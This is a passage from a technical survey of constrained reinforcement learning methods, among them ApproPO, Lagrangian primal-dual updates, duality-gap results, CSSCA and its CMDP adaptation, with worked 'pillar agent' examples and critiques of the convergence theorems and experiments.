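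where B bounds the length of z. More rounds shrink only the 1/√T term. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, that term is about 100/√T, so bringing it down to 1 takes 10,000 rounds, each of which may involve training a policy. Miryoosefi and colleagues cut the work by stopping each training run once its reward is good enough, and by keeping old policies for reuse.

The theorem allows any class of policies, including neural networks, and the measurements can be samples. In that sense ApproPO handles constraints that are stochastic and nonconvex in θ. But the reinforcement learner still has to deal with the nonconvexity, since it must get close to the global optimum for every λ. If the learner gets stuck at a poor local optimum, ε₀ is large and the bound is weak.

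A drawback of the mixture is that it can meet the limits on average even when each policy in it violates one of them. Suppose the pillar agent may only use θ ≥ 0, so that p lies between 0.5 and 1, and the limits are 0.32 collisions and 1.4 "left" choices per episode. No single policy meets both limits, because the first needs p ≥ 0.8 and the second p ≤ 0.7. A mixture that uses p = 0.5 in 62% of episodes and p close to 1 in the rest does meet them, with about 0.31 collisions and 1.38 "lefts". But in most episodes the agent runs a policy that collides half the time. The mixture counts as safe if the limits apply to the average over the coin toss, but not if they apply to each policy the agent runs.

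Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid in which a "Mars rover" has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and 5% of its moves are random. The limit on the discounted probability of hitting a rock was 0.2. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the limit and earned about the same reward as RCPO, a Lagrangian method, after a similar number of samples (around 8,000). Because ApproPO only looks for a point in the target set, the researchers had to give it a minimum reward, which they set slightly below what RCPO had achieved. Without that minimum, ApproPO would need a binary search over reward levels.

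A further experiment added a diversity constraint, which required the rover's visits to be close to uniform over the upper-right half of the grid. RCPO can't enforce this, because it handles only separate limits on individual measurements. ApproPO produced visibly more varied routes while keeping within the safety limit. The test was small, with a network of 8,704 weights, but it shows that the approach covers constraints that no fixed cost per step can express.

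### Convex constraints on the frequencies

The diversity constraint is convex in the occupancy measure without being linear. A limit on how far the agent's visits may differ from an expert's is another example. (The opposite demand, that they differ by at least some amount, would be nonconvex even in these variables.)

In *Double Duality*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) let both the objective and the constraint be convex functions of the visit frequencies. To avoid a variable for every state, they describe each state-action pair by a short list of features and work with the expected features under the policy. They then use Lagrangian duality to replace the constraint with a penalty for violating it, and Fenchel duality to write a convex function as the maximum of many linear ones. For example, x² is the largest value of 2yx − y² over all y. Once y is fixed, 2yx − y² is linear in x, so it can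 serve as an ordinary reward.

The total reward shortfall and the total violation over T episodes both grow like √T, so their averages shrink like 1/√T. These results cover two kinds of structured environment: kernelized nonlinear regulators, where the next state is an unknown matrix times known features, plus Gaussian noise, and low-rank MDPs, where the transition probabilities are inner products of two short, unknown feature vectors. The algorithm learns a model of the environment and requires a planning routine that finds the best policy under the most favourable model consistent with the data. Its guarantee, like ApproPO's, is for a mixture of policies.

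### Lagrangian methods and two objections

With a single cost limit, there is only one price to learn. Lagrangian methods work with the function

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) + λ(D(θ) − D0), λ ≥ 0,

and alternate between two updates. They change θ to reduce L, which amounts to training on the reward minus λ times the cost, and then change the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D(θ) − D0)).

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The subproblem has no cost constraint, so it is always feasible, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle it.

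Yu and colleagues raise two objections. First, each value of λ defines a new reinforcement learning problem, and solving even one takes a lot of computation for large agents. Second, the theory requires the best θ for each λ, but policy gradient methods are only known to reach a stationary point. L is also linear in λ but nonconvex in θ, so it is not convex-concave, and gradient updates on both can be unstable.

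The shortcut problem shows that instability can occur even when the policy is unrestricted. After subtracting the penalty λ, the shortcut is worth 10 − λ and the detour 4. When λ is below 6, the best response is to take the shortcut every time, which breaks the limit and raises λ. When λ is above 6, the best response is to take the detour every time, and λ falls. The policy keeps switching between the two, and in the long run it takes the shortcut in 32% of rounds. This average is right, but none of the individual policies is near the optimum. Lu and colleagues show similar oscillation in an experiment with a two-action problem.

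### What zero duality gap does and doesn't solve

For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of reward − λ(cost − D0) over all policies is at least the best reward within the limit, because λ(cost − D0) is never positive for a policy that meets the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds is the dual value, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best reward within the limit. In the shortcut problem, the lowest bound is at λ = 6, where it is 4 + 6 × 0.32 = 5.92. This equals the best reward within the limit, so the gap is zero.

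Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards if the Slater condition holds and the agent may use any stochastic policy. For any two sets of cost limits, a weighted average of the best policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. That policy's reward and costs are the same weighted average of the two original policies' rewards and costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, which together with the Slater condition rules out a gap.

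The argument fails for the pillar agent restricted to θ ≥ 0, because the average may not correspond to any policy the agent can use. Suppose the agent minimises the expected number of "lefts", 2p, with a collision limit of 0.32. The best single policy has p = 0.8 and makes 1.6 "lefts" per episode. For any λ > 0, 2p + λ(2p(1 − p) − 0.32) is concave in p, so its minimum is at p = 0.5 or p = 1, not 0.8. The best dual bound is 1.36, at λ = 2, which leaves a gap of 0.24. A mixture of p = 0.5 and p = 1 achieves exactly 1.36, so the bound is the optimal value for mixtures, which this agent isn't allowed to use.

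Paternain and colleagues also cover parametrised policies that can approximate any policy. If the total difference in action probabilities is at most ε in every state, restricting the agent to these policies lowers the dual value by at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁·B)·ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the reward per step, B bounds the constrained quantities and λ holds the multipliers for slightly tighter limits. With both bounds and a single multiplier equal to 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 2, on a scale where total reward can reach 100.

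They acknowledge that the networks people use often don't qualify, because they output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution over actions. A steering policy of this kind can't turn hard left half the time and hard right the other half. If its mean is in the middle, it will tend to drive into the pillar.

This partly answers Yu and colleagues. It shows that replacing the constraint with a penalty on the cost, weighted by λ, loses little if the policy class is rich enough. But Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that a reinforcement learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the global optimum for every λ. The second objection is to that assumption, so the theorem doesn't refute the objection.

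The theorem also concerns only the dual value, and knowing the optimal multiplier λ isn't enough to identify the right policy. In the shortcut problem, every policy is optimal for the penalized reward at λ = 6, including one that always takes the shortcut and always collides.

As for the first objection, Paternain and colleagues tried taking one policy gradient step instead of fully solving the inner problem. The task used a grid with a safe bridge and an unsafe one, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. When they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task.

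### Guarantees for the final policy

Older theory for Lagrangian methods mostly gives guarantees for averages over the whole run. A run whose policies alternate between expected costs of 0.1 and 0.54 averages 0.32, even though every second policy is far over the limit. To get a usable policy from such a run, one has to store all the policies and pick one at random, and Lu and colleagues point out that the one picked may violate the limit badly. Averaging the parameters instead does not work, as the example with θ = ±4 showed.

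Recent work therefore tries to make the last policy of the run solve the problem. Lu and colleagues add τ times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward, as a bonus for randomness. In the shortcut problem with τ = 0.5, the best response no longer jumps at λ = 6. The probability of taking the shortcut instead falls smoothly from 0.88 at λ = 5 to 0.12 at λ = 7. It equals 0.32 at λ ≈ 6.38, so λ can settle there and the final policy randomizes correctly. In general, the policy earns somewhat less of the original reward because of the bonus, so τ has to shrink with the desired accuracy ε.

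They also show that a single policy update per price update is enough. A small change in price moves the best response only a little, so a policy that starts close to the best response can stay close. This answers the first objection for small problems. The table gives their comparison with earlier results from the 2023 paper *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Montenegro and coauthors (2024), and Mondal and Aggarwal (2026). "Tabular" means the agent can set its action probabilities separately in each state. A log-linear policy makes them proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. The third column ignores constants and logarithms.

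| Method | Policies | Gradient evaluations for accuracy ε | Main extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, inner problem solved closely | Tabular | ε⁻² | None |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price update | Tabular | ε^(−3.5) | Good starting policy |
| Lu and colleagues, with features | Log-linear | ε^(−3.5) | Approximation error of order ε⁴ |
| *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient* | Log-linear | ε⁻⁶ | One constraint; approximation error of order ε⁸ |
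| Mondal and Aggarwal | General | ε⁻⁴ | One constraint; approximation error of order ε⁶; nondegenerate policy |
| Montenegro and coauthors | General | ε⁻⁶ | Runs can start in any state; nondegenerate policy |

Halving ε multiplies the work by 4 in the first row, about 11 in the second and 64 in the last. Lu and colleagues state their main theorems for exact policy updates and treat errors separately.

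The guarantee is useful only if the approximation error is small. The one-parameter pillar agent is log-linear, with a single feature that equals 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", but that feature can't express that going left is safe after a "left" and disastrous after a "right". The error is therefore large, and the guarantee is vacuous.

### Hidden convexity

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier. They maximize the entropy of the occupancy measure, so that the policy explores as widely as possible, subject to a convex constraint on that measure, such as a cost limit. They penalize the objective by a fixed multiple of the squared violation and follow its gradient in θ, estimated from sampled runs. They assume only that some policy satisfies the constraint, not the stronger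 Slater condition.

The last policy is provably close to the global optimum and nearly feasible on average, even though the problem is nonconvex in θ. This follows from what *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls hidden convexity, meaning that an invertible change of variables makes the problem convex. If a feasible policy is not optimal, moving its visit frequencies slightly towards those of the best policy improves the objective and keeps the constraint satisfied. If a small change in frequencies always corresponds to a small change in θ, then a small change in θ can achieve the same improvement, so every stationary point must be a global optimum.

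The pillar agent at θ = 1.386 is stationary but not optimal because the second condition fails. Moving its visit frequencies towards "always right" would take them off the curve of frequencies that its policy class can produce.

Wolf and colleagues' theory covers finite problems and softmax policies with a separate parameter for each state and action. One reference action per state has its parameter fixed at zero, which makes the map from θ to frequencies invertible. Their proof that such policies can approximate every policy also assumes that runs may start in any state. Within these limits, the constraint can be estimated from samples and nonconvex in θ, and the guarantee is stronger than convergence to a stationary point. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a sample complexity of about ε⁻⁶ for a penalty method of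 this type.

Wolf and colleagues also ran the method on two continuous-control tasks, where it scaled well and stayed feasible late in training, but their theory doesn't cover these tasks. Neural networks generally have many parameter settings that produce the same behaviour, so the map from θ to visit frequencies isn't invertible.

The nondegeneracy condition in the last two rows of the table has a similar problem. It requires every direction in θ to change the policy's behaviour by at least a fixed amount, as measured by H, the second derivative of the KL divergence. For the pillar agent, H is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the agent becomes more decisive. In a network with rectified linear units, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change any action, so H is zero in some directions. For such policies, a stationary point in θ is a more realistic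 goal, and Yu and colleagues set this goal for their own algorithm.

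## Approximating constraints that are both sampled and nonconvex

A method that only has to reach a stationary point in θ can go back to local surrogates, but it must build them from samples and handle cases where they leave no feasible point. In 2018, Liu and colleagues addressed both problems with constrained stochastic successive convex approximation (CSSCA), a general algorithm for nonconvex stochastic optimisation that they tested on wireless communications problems. Yu and colleagues adapted it to CMDPs a year later, and their claim to handle stochastic and nonconvex constraints depends on CSSCA.

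### Average, then optimise or repair

CSSCA is for problems of the form

minimise E[g₀(x, ξ)] subject to E[g₁(x, ξ)] ≤ 0, with x in X,

where ξ is random, X is a closed, bounded and convex set, and g₀ and g₁ may both be nonconvex. At update t the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws ξᵗ and builds a strongly convex surrogate for each function at the current point. The simplest is g(xᵗ, ξᵗ) + ∇g(xᵗ, ξᵗ)ᵀ(x − xᵗ) + τ‖x − xᵗ‖².
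2. It averages each new surrogate ĝ with the earlier ones, ḡᵗ = (1 − ρ)ḡᵗ⁻¹ + ρĝ.
3. It finds the point x̄ in X where the objective's average ḡ₀ is lowest, subject to ḡ₁ ≤ 0.
4. If no point satisfies ḡ₁ ≤ 0, it takes x̄ to be the point where ḡ₁ is lowest.
5. It moves part of the way, xᵗ⁺¹ = (1 − η)xᵗ + ηx̄.

Step 4, the repair step, ignores the objective, as CPO's recovery step does. It always has a solution, because a strongly convex function has a minimum on any closed convex set. With several constraints, it minimises the largest of their surrogates.

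The constant τ can be any positive number, so the user doesn't have to bound the constraint's curvature as in NOVA. The surrogate may then fall below the true function, and the iterates may violate the constraint. Liu and colleagues point out that upper bounds wouldn't prevent this anyway once the constraint is sampled. CSSCA is therefore designed to satisfy the constraint in the limit, not throughout the run.

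Suppose the pillar agent knows its costs exactly and starts at θ = 1, where its expected cost of 0.393 is above the limit of 0.32. With τ = 0.125, the surrogate is the same one that NOVA had no feasible point for, because its minimum of 0.327, at θ ≈ 1.73, is also above the limit. CSSCA moves towards that minimum, and with η = 0.1 this step takes θ to 1.073 and lowers the cost to 0.380. A new surrogate built there has a minimum of about 0.310, so the next subproblem is feasible and CSSCA takes the reward into account again.

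Surrogates built from single runs are much cruder. At θ = 1, a run with a collision gives an estimated cost of 1 and a slope of −0.46. The surrogate's minimum is 0.57, so the subproblem is infeasible. A run without a collision gives a cost and a slope of 0, and the subproblem allows every θ within 1.6 of the current one. CSSCA averages these surrogates because neither is much use alone.

### Why the average has to move faster than the policy

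If ρ stays at 0.01, the average of single samples remains about as noisy as a plain average of 199 of them, however long the algorithm runs. The noise disappears only if ρ shrinks towards zero. But a smaller ρ also makes the average reach further back, over roughly 1/ρ updates, and the surrogates from those updates were built at earlier points.

Suppose the pillar agent has moved from θ = 2.4 to θ = 1.4 within the averaging period. At θ = 1.4, the true cost is 0.317 and the true slope is −0.192. The exact surrogate built at θ = 2.4, with τ = 0.125, gives a cost of 0.405 and a slope of −0.377 at that point. A surrogate built at θ = 1.5 is much closer, giving 0.318 and −0.214.

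Over 1/ρ updates, x moves by roughly η/ρ times its distance from x̄, so the old surrogates stay accurate only if η/ρ goes to zero as well. Liu and colleagues make this precise with a lemma about averages that track a moving target. The gap between the average and the target goes to zero if the target's change per update, divided by ρ, goes to zero. Here the target is the true value and slope at xᵗ, which change by order η per update.

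The step sizes must meet the same conditions as when only the objective is random. For example, ρ = t^(−0.6) and η = t^(−0.9) meet them. With these step sizes, the average after 10,000 updates is about as accurate as an average of 500 samples, and x moves by about 6% of its distance from x̄ over the averaging period.

Averaging also avoids two requirements of the SQP method of Shen and colleagues. That method uses growing batches to reduce the noise in each update, while CSSCA can use one sample per update because its average becomes more accurate over time. The SQP method also requires independent estimates of the constraint's value and gradient. In CSSCA, both enter the surrogate linearly, so estimating them from the same run doesn't bias the averaged surrogate. The solution x̄ can still be biased, but this bias shrinks as the noise does.

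In practice the ratio η/ρ can be far from zero. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues used ρ = (1 + t)^(−0.9) and η = 15/(15 + t). With these choices the ratio tends to zero, as the condition requires, but it is still about seven after 1,000 updates. The algorithm converged well anyway, so a small ratio is evidently not necessary in every problem.

### Why the limit is feasible and stationary

Once the averaged surrogates match the true functions at the current point, in value and in slope, the proof has two parts.

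The first part deals with the constraint and argues by contradiction. Suppose the violation exceeds some ε > 0 at infinitely many updates, and that the distance between xᵗ and x̄ shrinks to zero along a subsequence of them. The limit then solves either a limiting subproblem or a limiting repair problem. If it solves the subproblem, it satisfies the constraint, which contradicts the assumption that the violation exceeds ε. If it solves the repair problem, it is a stationary point of the violation, and a separate argument rules this out.

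So x̄ must stay some distance away from xᵗ at those updates. Because the surrogates are strongly convex, each step then lowers the true violation by at least a fixed multiple of η. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the violation can't stay above ε forever. Later steps are too small to raise it far above ε again, so it stays below 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, every limit point is feasible.

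The second part applies similar reasoning to the objective. If x̄ stayed away from xᵗ, the objective would fall without limit, which is impossible for a bounded function. Liu and colleagues show that the distance between them in fact goes to zero, so every limit point solves its own limiting subproblem. If that subproblem satisfies the Slater condition, the limit point meets the first-order optimality conditions. These conditions depend only on values and slopes at that point, where the surrogates match the true functions, so the point is also stationary for the original problem.

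The argument that rules out stationary points of the violation needs a feasible start and small first steps. Let α be the smallest violation at any infeasible stationary point. In the pillar problem, α is 0.18, at θ = 0. If the first steps are small enough, the violation stays below α/4 until the surrogates are accurate, and after that the steps reduce it whenever it exceeds ε. How small the first steps must be depends on how long the surrogates take to become accurate. This varies between runs, so a step size chosen in advance may not work for all of them. Liu and colleagues report that their simulations converged without small first steps.

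One of those simulations had a base station with eight antennas and four users. The task was to minimise transmit power while keeping each user's expected data rate above a target, despite errors in the channel estimates. Liu and colleagues compared CSSCA with sample average approximation (SAA), which used 200 samples and a deterministic convex approximation method. Both reached the same power and met the targets closely, but CSSCA took far less computing time. An online method based on Lagrange multipliers did not converge properly and used much more power. A second simulation, with 64 antennas and a nonconvex limit on average power, gave similar results.

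### The version for CMDPs

Yu and colleagues apply CSSCA to the policy parameter θ. At update k the agent runs the current policy once, or several times to reduce the noise. It records the total cost D* and estimates the gradient ∇D* with the policy gradient theorem. The surrogate for the cost is

D̃(θ) = D* + (∇D*)ᵀ(θ − θₖ) + τ‖θ − θₖ‖²,

and the surrogate for the objective J has the same form. The agent averages both with weight ρₖ, solves the subproblem or takes the repair step, and moves a fraction ηₖ of the way to the solution. Yu and colleagues suggest ηₖ = k^(−c₁) and ρₖ = k^(−c₂), with 0.5 < c₂ < c₁ < 1.

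The subproblem is a quadratically constrained quadratic program: it minimises a quadratic function subject to a quadratic limit. Yu and colleagues suggest solving it with an interior-point method, a general-purpose solver for convex problems. The subproblem is easier to solve when there is only one cost limit. Every surrogate has the same curvature in every direction, so the averaged cost surrogate is a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from some centre, and the allowed set is a ball around that centre. The averaged objective has the same shape around a different centre, so the solution is the point of the ball nearest to the objective's centre. If the ball is empty, the repair step moves toward the centre of the cost surrogate.

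Each update therefore takes little computation, even for a large network. The agent stores only a vector and a number for each surrogate, and it doesn't need the matrix H that CPO uses to measure changes in behaviour. But the quadratic term measures plain distance in θ, so it is the same for steps of equal length, whether they change the agent's behaviour a lot or hardly at all.

Yu and colleagues also describe versions for several agents but did not test them. If each agent has its own states and its own cost limit, the surrogates split into parts, so each agent can solve its own subproblem.

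### Estimating an endless run

When a task has no natural end, Yu and colleagues stop each run at a random step T, where T = t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. The run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the sum of undiscounted costs up to T equals, on average, the expected discounted total. Runs get longer as γ approaches 1, averaging 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

The estimator printed by Yu and colleagues also multiplies this sum by 1 − γ, which a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper rightly questioned. The unscaled sum already has the correct expectation, so with γ = 0.99 the printed estimate is 100 times too small. This mostly changes the effective step size for the reward, but it matters more for the cost, because a policy with an expected cost of 10 would appear to have a cost of 0.1 and would pass a limit of 1. The formula is correct if the limit is also scaled by 1 − γ, but their definition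 of the CMDP does not scale it.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem of Yu and colleagues, Theorem 4, is about this algorithm. They assume throughout that rewards and costs per step are bounded and that θ belongs to a closed and bounded set Θ. The theorem adds these conditions:

- The step sizes ηₖ and ρₖ have infinite sums, their squares have finite sums, ηₖ/ρₖ goes to zero, and ηₖ is decreasing.
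- For every realisation, J*(θ) and D*(θ) are continuously differentiable in θ. They and their derivatives are Lipschitz continuous, with one set of constants for all realisations, so none of them can change arbitrarily fast.
- The first step size is small enough.
- Either the initial policy is feasible, or every stationary point of the problem "minimise α subject to D(θ) ≤ D0 + α" is feasible for the CMDP.
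- Some subsequence of the policies converges to a point θ̃.
- The limiting cost surrogate at θ̃ is strictly below D0 at some θ.

Under these conditions, θ̃ is a stationary point of the CMDP with probability one.

The fifth condition is mild because any sequence in a closed and bounded set has a convergent subsequence. The last condition concerns the limiting surrogate, which is the exact quadratic at θ̃ and has the minimum D(θ̃) − ‖∇D(θ̃)‖²/(4τ) over all θ. If θ̃ is strictly within the cost limit, the condition holds. If the cost at θ̃ is exactly D0 and θ̃ isn't at the edge of Θ, the condition holds when ∇D(θ̃) is nonzero. NOVA requires much the same condition, and both edges of the gap in the pillar problem satisfy it.

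As with NOVA, the theorem allows the pillar agent to end up at θ = 1.386, on the wrong side of the pillar. It also gives no bound on the number of updates.

### Samples that depend on the policy

Reviewers of the paper by Yu and colleagues asked what it added to the result of Liu and colleagues, and one called it "a pretty straightforward application" to CMDPs. Yu and colleagues reply in the published version that reinforcement learning requires estimating the policy gradient and verifying the Lipschitz condition. According to the summary of the reviews, their response mostly settled the concerns about overlap. But the theorem handles one real difference between the two settings awkwardly.

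In the wireless problems, each draw of ξ gives a function g(x, ξ), so requiring that function to be smooth makes sense. The second condition of Theorem 4 applies the same requirement to D*(θ), but for a CMDP it is unclear which function must be smooth. Once the pillar agent has hit the pillar, that run's cost is 1 for every θ, so its derivative is 0, but the policy gradient estimate from the same run is 1 − 2p. If we instead fix the random numbers behind the agent's choices, the cost jumps between 0 and 1 as θ changes, so it isn't even continuous.

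A better candidate is the run's cost multiplied by the run's probability under θ and divided by its probability under θₖ. This is a smooth function of θ in the pillar problem. At θₖ, its value is the run's cost and its slope is the policy gradient estimate. However, it depends on θₖ as well as on the run, so the theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't cover it.

The proof can probably be repaired, because the algorithm uses only the estimated value and slope at θₖ. The averaging lemma requires that these estimates be correct on average, given everything that has happened so far, that their variances be bounded, and that the true D and ∇D vary smoothly with θ. The pillar problem meets all three requirements. Its estimates never exceed 1 in size, and D is a smooth function of θ. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work on when the expected reward and its gradient are Lipschitz, a property closer to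 what the proof requires than the condition they state.

These requirements still need to be checked for each particular neural network. Networks with rectified linear units, for example, are not differentiable at some values of their weights.

### The actor-critic version

Totals over whole runs are noisy, so Yu and colleagues also offer a version that updates θ after every action. An actor-critic method trains a second function, the critic, to predict future costs. The surrogate's slope is then δ∇log π(a|s), where

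δ = d − D + V(s′) − V(s).

Here d is the cost of the latest action, D is a running average of the cost per step, and V is the critic's prediction before and after the action. A second critic does the same for the reward.

Yu and colleagues say that this version needs estimates that are correct on average after each step, so they replace the discounted total with the long-run average per step. The discounted total gives early collisions the most weight, but an agent that has ten collisions and then never has another has a long-run average cost of zero, so it satisfies any positive limit on the average.

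Theorem 4 does not cover this version, since it concerns the first algorithm and the discounted problem. It does not extend directly, because the slope estimate is correct on average only if V is accurate for the current policy, and a critic of limited flexibility may never be accurate. The averaging lemma allows a bias only if the bias multiplied by ρ has a finite sum, and a constant bias violates this condition because ρ has an infinite sum.

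The states also come from one continuing run, so their distribution still partly reflects earlier policies. A proof would need to show that the critic and the state distribution adjust quickly enough as θ changes, but the theorem sets no conditions on the critic's step sizes.

### Where the repair step gets stuck

The repair step follows the slope of the cost, so it can stop at an infeasible stationary point, which is a policy that breaks the limit but whose cost no small change lowers. To cover infeasible starts, Yu and colleagues assume that no such points exist. One reviewer called this assumption too strong because it practically guarantees that any method can solve the problem. That is roughly true of finding a feasible policy, since ordinary gradient descent on D would normally do it, but not of finding a feasible policy with a high reward.

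The pillar problem violates the assumption at θ = 0, where the expected cost peaks at 0.5. As with NOVA, an exact surrogate built there has no feasible point for any τ. Every such surrogate is lowest at θ = 0, so the repair step doesn't move the agent.

Noise in the estimated cost can move the agent away from θ = 0. Noise in the estimated slope of the cost can't, because at θ = 0 that estimate is zero for every run, with or without a collision. Suppose the reward favours going right and the first run is "left, left". The estimated cost is then 0, so the subproblem is feasible and the objective's surrogate moves θ towards "right". D now decreases as θ moves further from 0, so later repair steps tend to move it further in that direction. Subtracting a baseline from the cost, a common way to reduce noise, would make the slope estimates at θ = 0 noisy too.

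A local minimum of D above the limit is a more serious trap. Suppose the passage on the left has a rough wall, so that passing on that side costs 0.4, while a collision still costs 1. The expected cost becomes

D = 2p(1 − p) + 0.4p²,

which is highest at p = 0.625, or θ ≈ 0.51. To the right of that point on the θ line, D falls as θ rises, but it never goes below 0.4. If θ must stay between −5 and 5, an agent that starts at θ = 1 and repairs its policy with exact costs moves towards θ = 5, where the cost is about 0.408. Every policy with θ below −1.46 would satisfy the limit, but reaching those policies means first going through higher costs. Noise might carry the agent across early on. Later it is unlikely to, because the averages become accurate and the steps become small.

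Liu and colleagues suggest running the algorithm from several random starting points. Yu and colleagues add that once any iterate is feasible, it can serve as a new starting point, and the assumption about infeasible stationary points is no longer needed. This helps in the original pillar problem, where an agent with exact costs soon reaches a feasible policy from θ = 1. But an agent with sampled costs can't be certain it has reached one, and checking takes extra runs. For a neural network, nobody can list the stationary points of D to test the assumption directly.

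### The control experiment

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the linear-quadratic regulator, with 15 state variables and 8 control variables. The policy is the matrix F, which has 120 entries. The initial state was uniform between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, and nothing else was random. They chose the cost limit so that the best unconstrained controller would exceed it, and they started from F = 0, which also exceeded it. The step sizes were ηₖ = ⅔k^(−3/4) and ρₖ = ⅔k^(−2/3).

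In the run they plot, the policy became feasible after about 100 updates, and the objective then generally decreased. They compared the algorithm with a Lagrangian method that alternates between gradient steps on F and on the multiplier. The table gives means and standard deviations over 50 replicates. "Near the minimum" means the objective exceeds the minimum by less than 0.02%.

| Method | Minimum objective | Updates to reach it | Objective near the minimum | Updates to reach it |
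|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 30.689 ± 0.114 | 2,001 ± 1,172 | 30.694 ± 0.114 | 604.3 ± 722.4 |
| Lagrangian | 30.693 ± 0.113 | 7,492 ± 1,780 | 30.699 ± 0.113 | 5,464 ± 2,116 |

The two methods found almost equally good controllers. The surrogate method needed about a quarter as many updates to reach its minimum and about a ninth as many to come near it. Its update counts varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 722 around a mean of 604, so some replicates must have needed many more updates than the average.

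The comparison counts updates rather than computing time. Yu and colleagues also don't say how they chose the Lagrangian method's step sizes, which can strongly affect its speed. One reviewer complained that the submitted version had no repeated trials. After Yu and colleagues responded, the reviewer found the new results more convincing but still not as strong as they could be.

The larger problem is that this experiment hardly tests what is difficult about reinforcement learning. The program estimates the objective and the cost by drawing an initial state and using the known dynamics to calculate what follows. It never has to estimate a policy gradient from the agent's actions. The distribution of initial states doesn't depend on F, so the samples are of the same kind as in the wireless problems, and the smoothness condition has a clear meaning, at least while the system is stable. Yu and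 colleagues kept the steps small to avoid instability.

The constraint didn't have to be stochastic either. With this distribution of initial states, the expected cost is exactly one third of the sum of the diagonal entries of P, the matrix that gives the cost from each initial state. The program could have calculated this at every update, so the problem belongs in the upper right cell of the grid, where the constraint is deterministic and nonconvex.

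The regulator is also an easy test of the repair step. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that policy gradient methods find the global optimum of the unconstrained regulator. Since the cost D has the same form as the objective, following its gradient should lead to the lowest achievable cost instead of getting stuck at a point like the rough wall. Every replicate did reach a feasible policy. There is no such assurance for a neural network that learns to control a robot from sampled runs, and Yu and colleagues report no experiment of that kind.

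The step sizes in the experiment are also far from the theorem's limit. The ratio ηₖ/ρₖ is k^(−1/12), which is still 0.53 after 2,000 updates and would take 10¹² updates to reach 0.1. The results show that the algorithm can work even when the ratio is not small, at least on a smooth problem with little noise.

Yu and colleagues state that their goal is to find a safe policy, not to stay safe while learning. In the run they plot, roughly the first 100 policies broke the cost limit. This is harmless in simulation, but a physical system would have had to run those policies. The theorem guarantees only that any excess over the limit eventually shrinks to zero. It gives no bound on how many updates this takes or how large the excess may be in the meantime.

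## Reusing samples and bounding the number of updates

The convergence theorem of Yu and colleagues describes where their algorithm ends up, but not how many runs it takes to get close. The same is true of the theorem for CSSCA, the general method they adapted. Researchers have since tried to get more out of each sample in these algorithms and to bound the number needed.

### What counts as close enough

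The sample complexity of a method is the number of random samples that it needs, in the worst case, to reach a given accuracy ε. No finite number of samples can usually pin down an exact stationary point, so the theory settles for an approximate one. With a single cost limit, θ is ε-stationary if some multiplier λ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

- ‖∇J(θ) + λ∇D(θ)‖ ≤ ε, so the slopes of the objective and the constraint nearly cancel;
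- D(θ) ≤ D0 + ε, so the policy is nearly feasible;
- λ·|D(θ) − D0| ≤ ε, so λ is close to zero unless the cost is close to the limit.

With ε = 0, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order test for a constrained optimum.

An ε-stationary policy can be far from any stationary one. Suppose the reward in the pillar problem favours going right, so J = 2p. Then θ = 1.4, close to the edge of the gap, is ε-stationary for ε = 0.005, with λ = 1.65. But θ = 6 is also ε-stationary, with λ = 0, although the agent then goes left nearly every time and no stationary point is nearby. The slope of J is small there only because the agent's choice is nearly certain, so changing θ hardly affects it.

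### Slack variables instead of a repair step

When CSSCA's subproblem is infeasible, it takes a repair step that ignores the reward. Ye and Cui (2019), in *Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for General Stochastic Optimization Problems*, avoid this by letting the algorithm exceed the limit at a price. With one cost limit, each update solves

minimise J̄(θ) + κs subject to D̄(θ) − D0 ≤ s and s ≥ 0,

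where J̄ and D̄ are the averaged surrogates, s is a slack variable that measures the excess, and κ is its price. This subproblem is always feasible, because s can be as large as necessary. The averaging and the partial steps are the same as in CSSCA.

The algorithm can start anywhere in the bounded convex set that contains θ. Ye and Cui prove that the algorithm has a limit point that is stationary for the penalised problem. If s is zero there, the point is also stationary for the original problem. If not, they suggest restarting from a random point.

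They also state that the penalised and original problems have the same optimal value once κ is large enough, provided the original problem is feasible and the functions are smooth. This needs a further regularity condition. For example, when minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only feasible point is x = 0, but the penalised problem has its minimum at −1/(2κ), which is infeasible for every κ.

In the pillar problem, if κ is below 1.67, the reward gained by moving right outweighs the penalty everywhere in the gap. An agent that starts at θ = 2, knows its costs exactly and takes small steps will then cross to the better side and end up feasible, but on the way it runs policies that collide up to half the time. If κ is above 1.67, the agent stops at the edge of the gap, as NOVA did. A lower κ is not always better. If the agent may only use θ ≥ 0, then with the same low κ it moves to θ = 0 and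 stays there, with an expected cost of 0.5.

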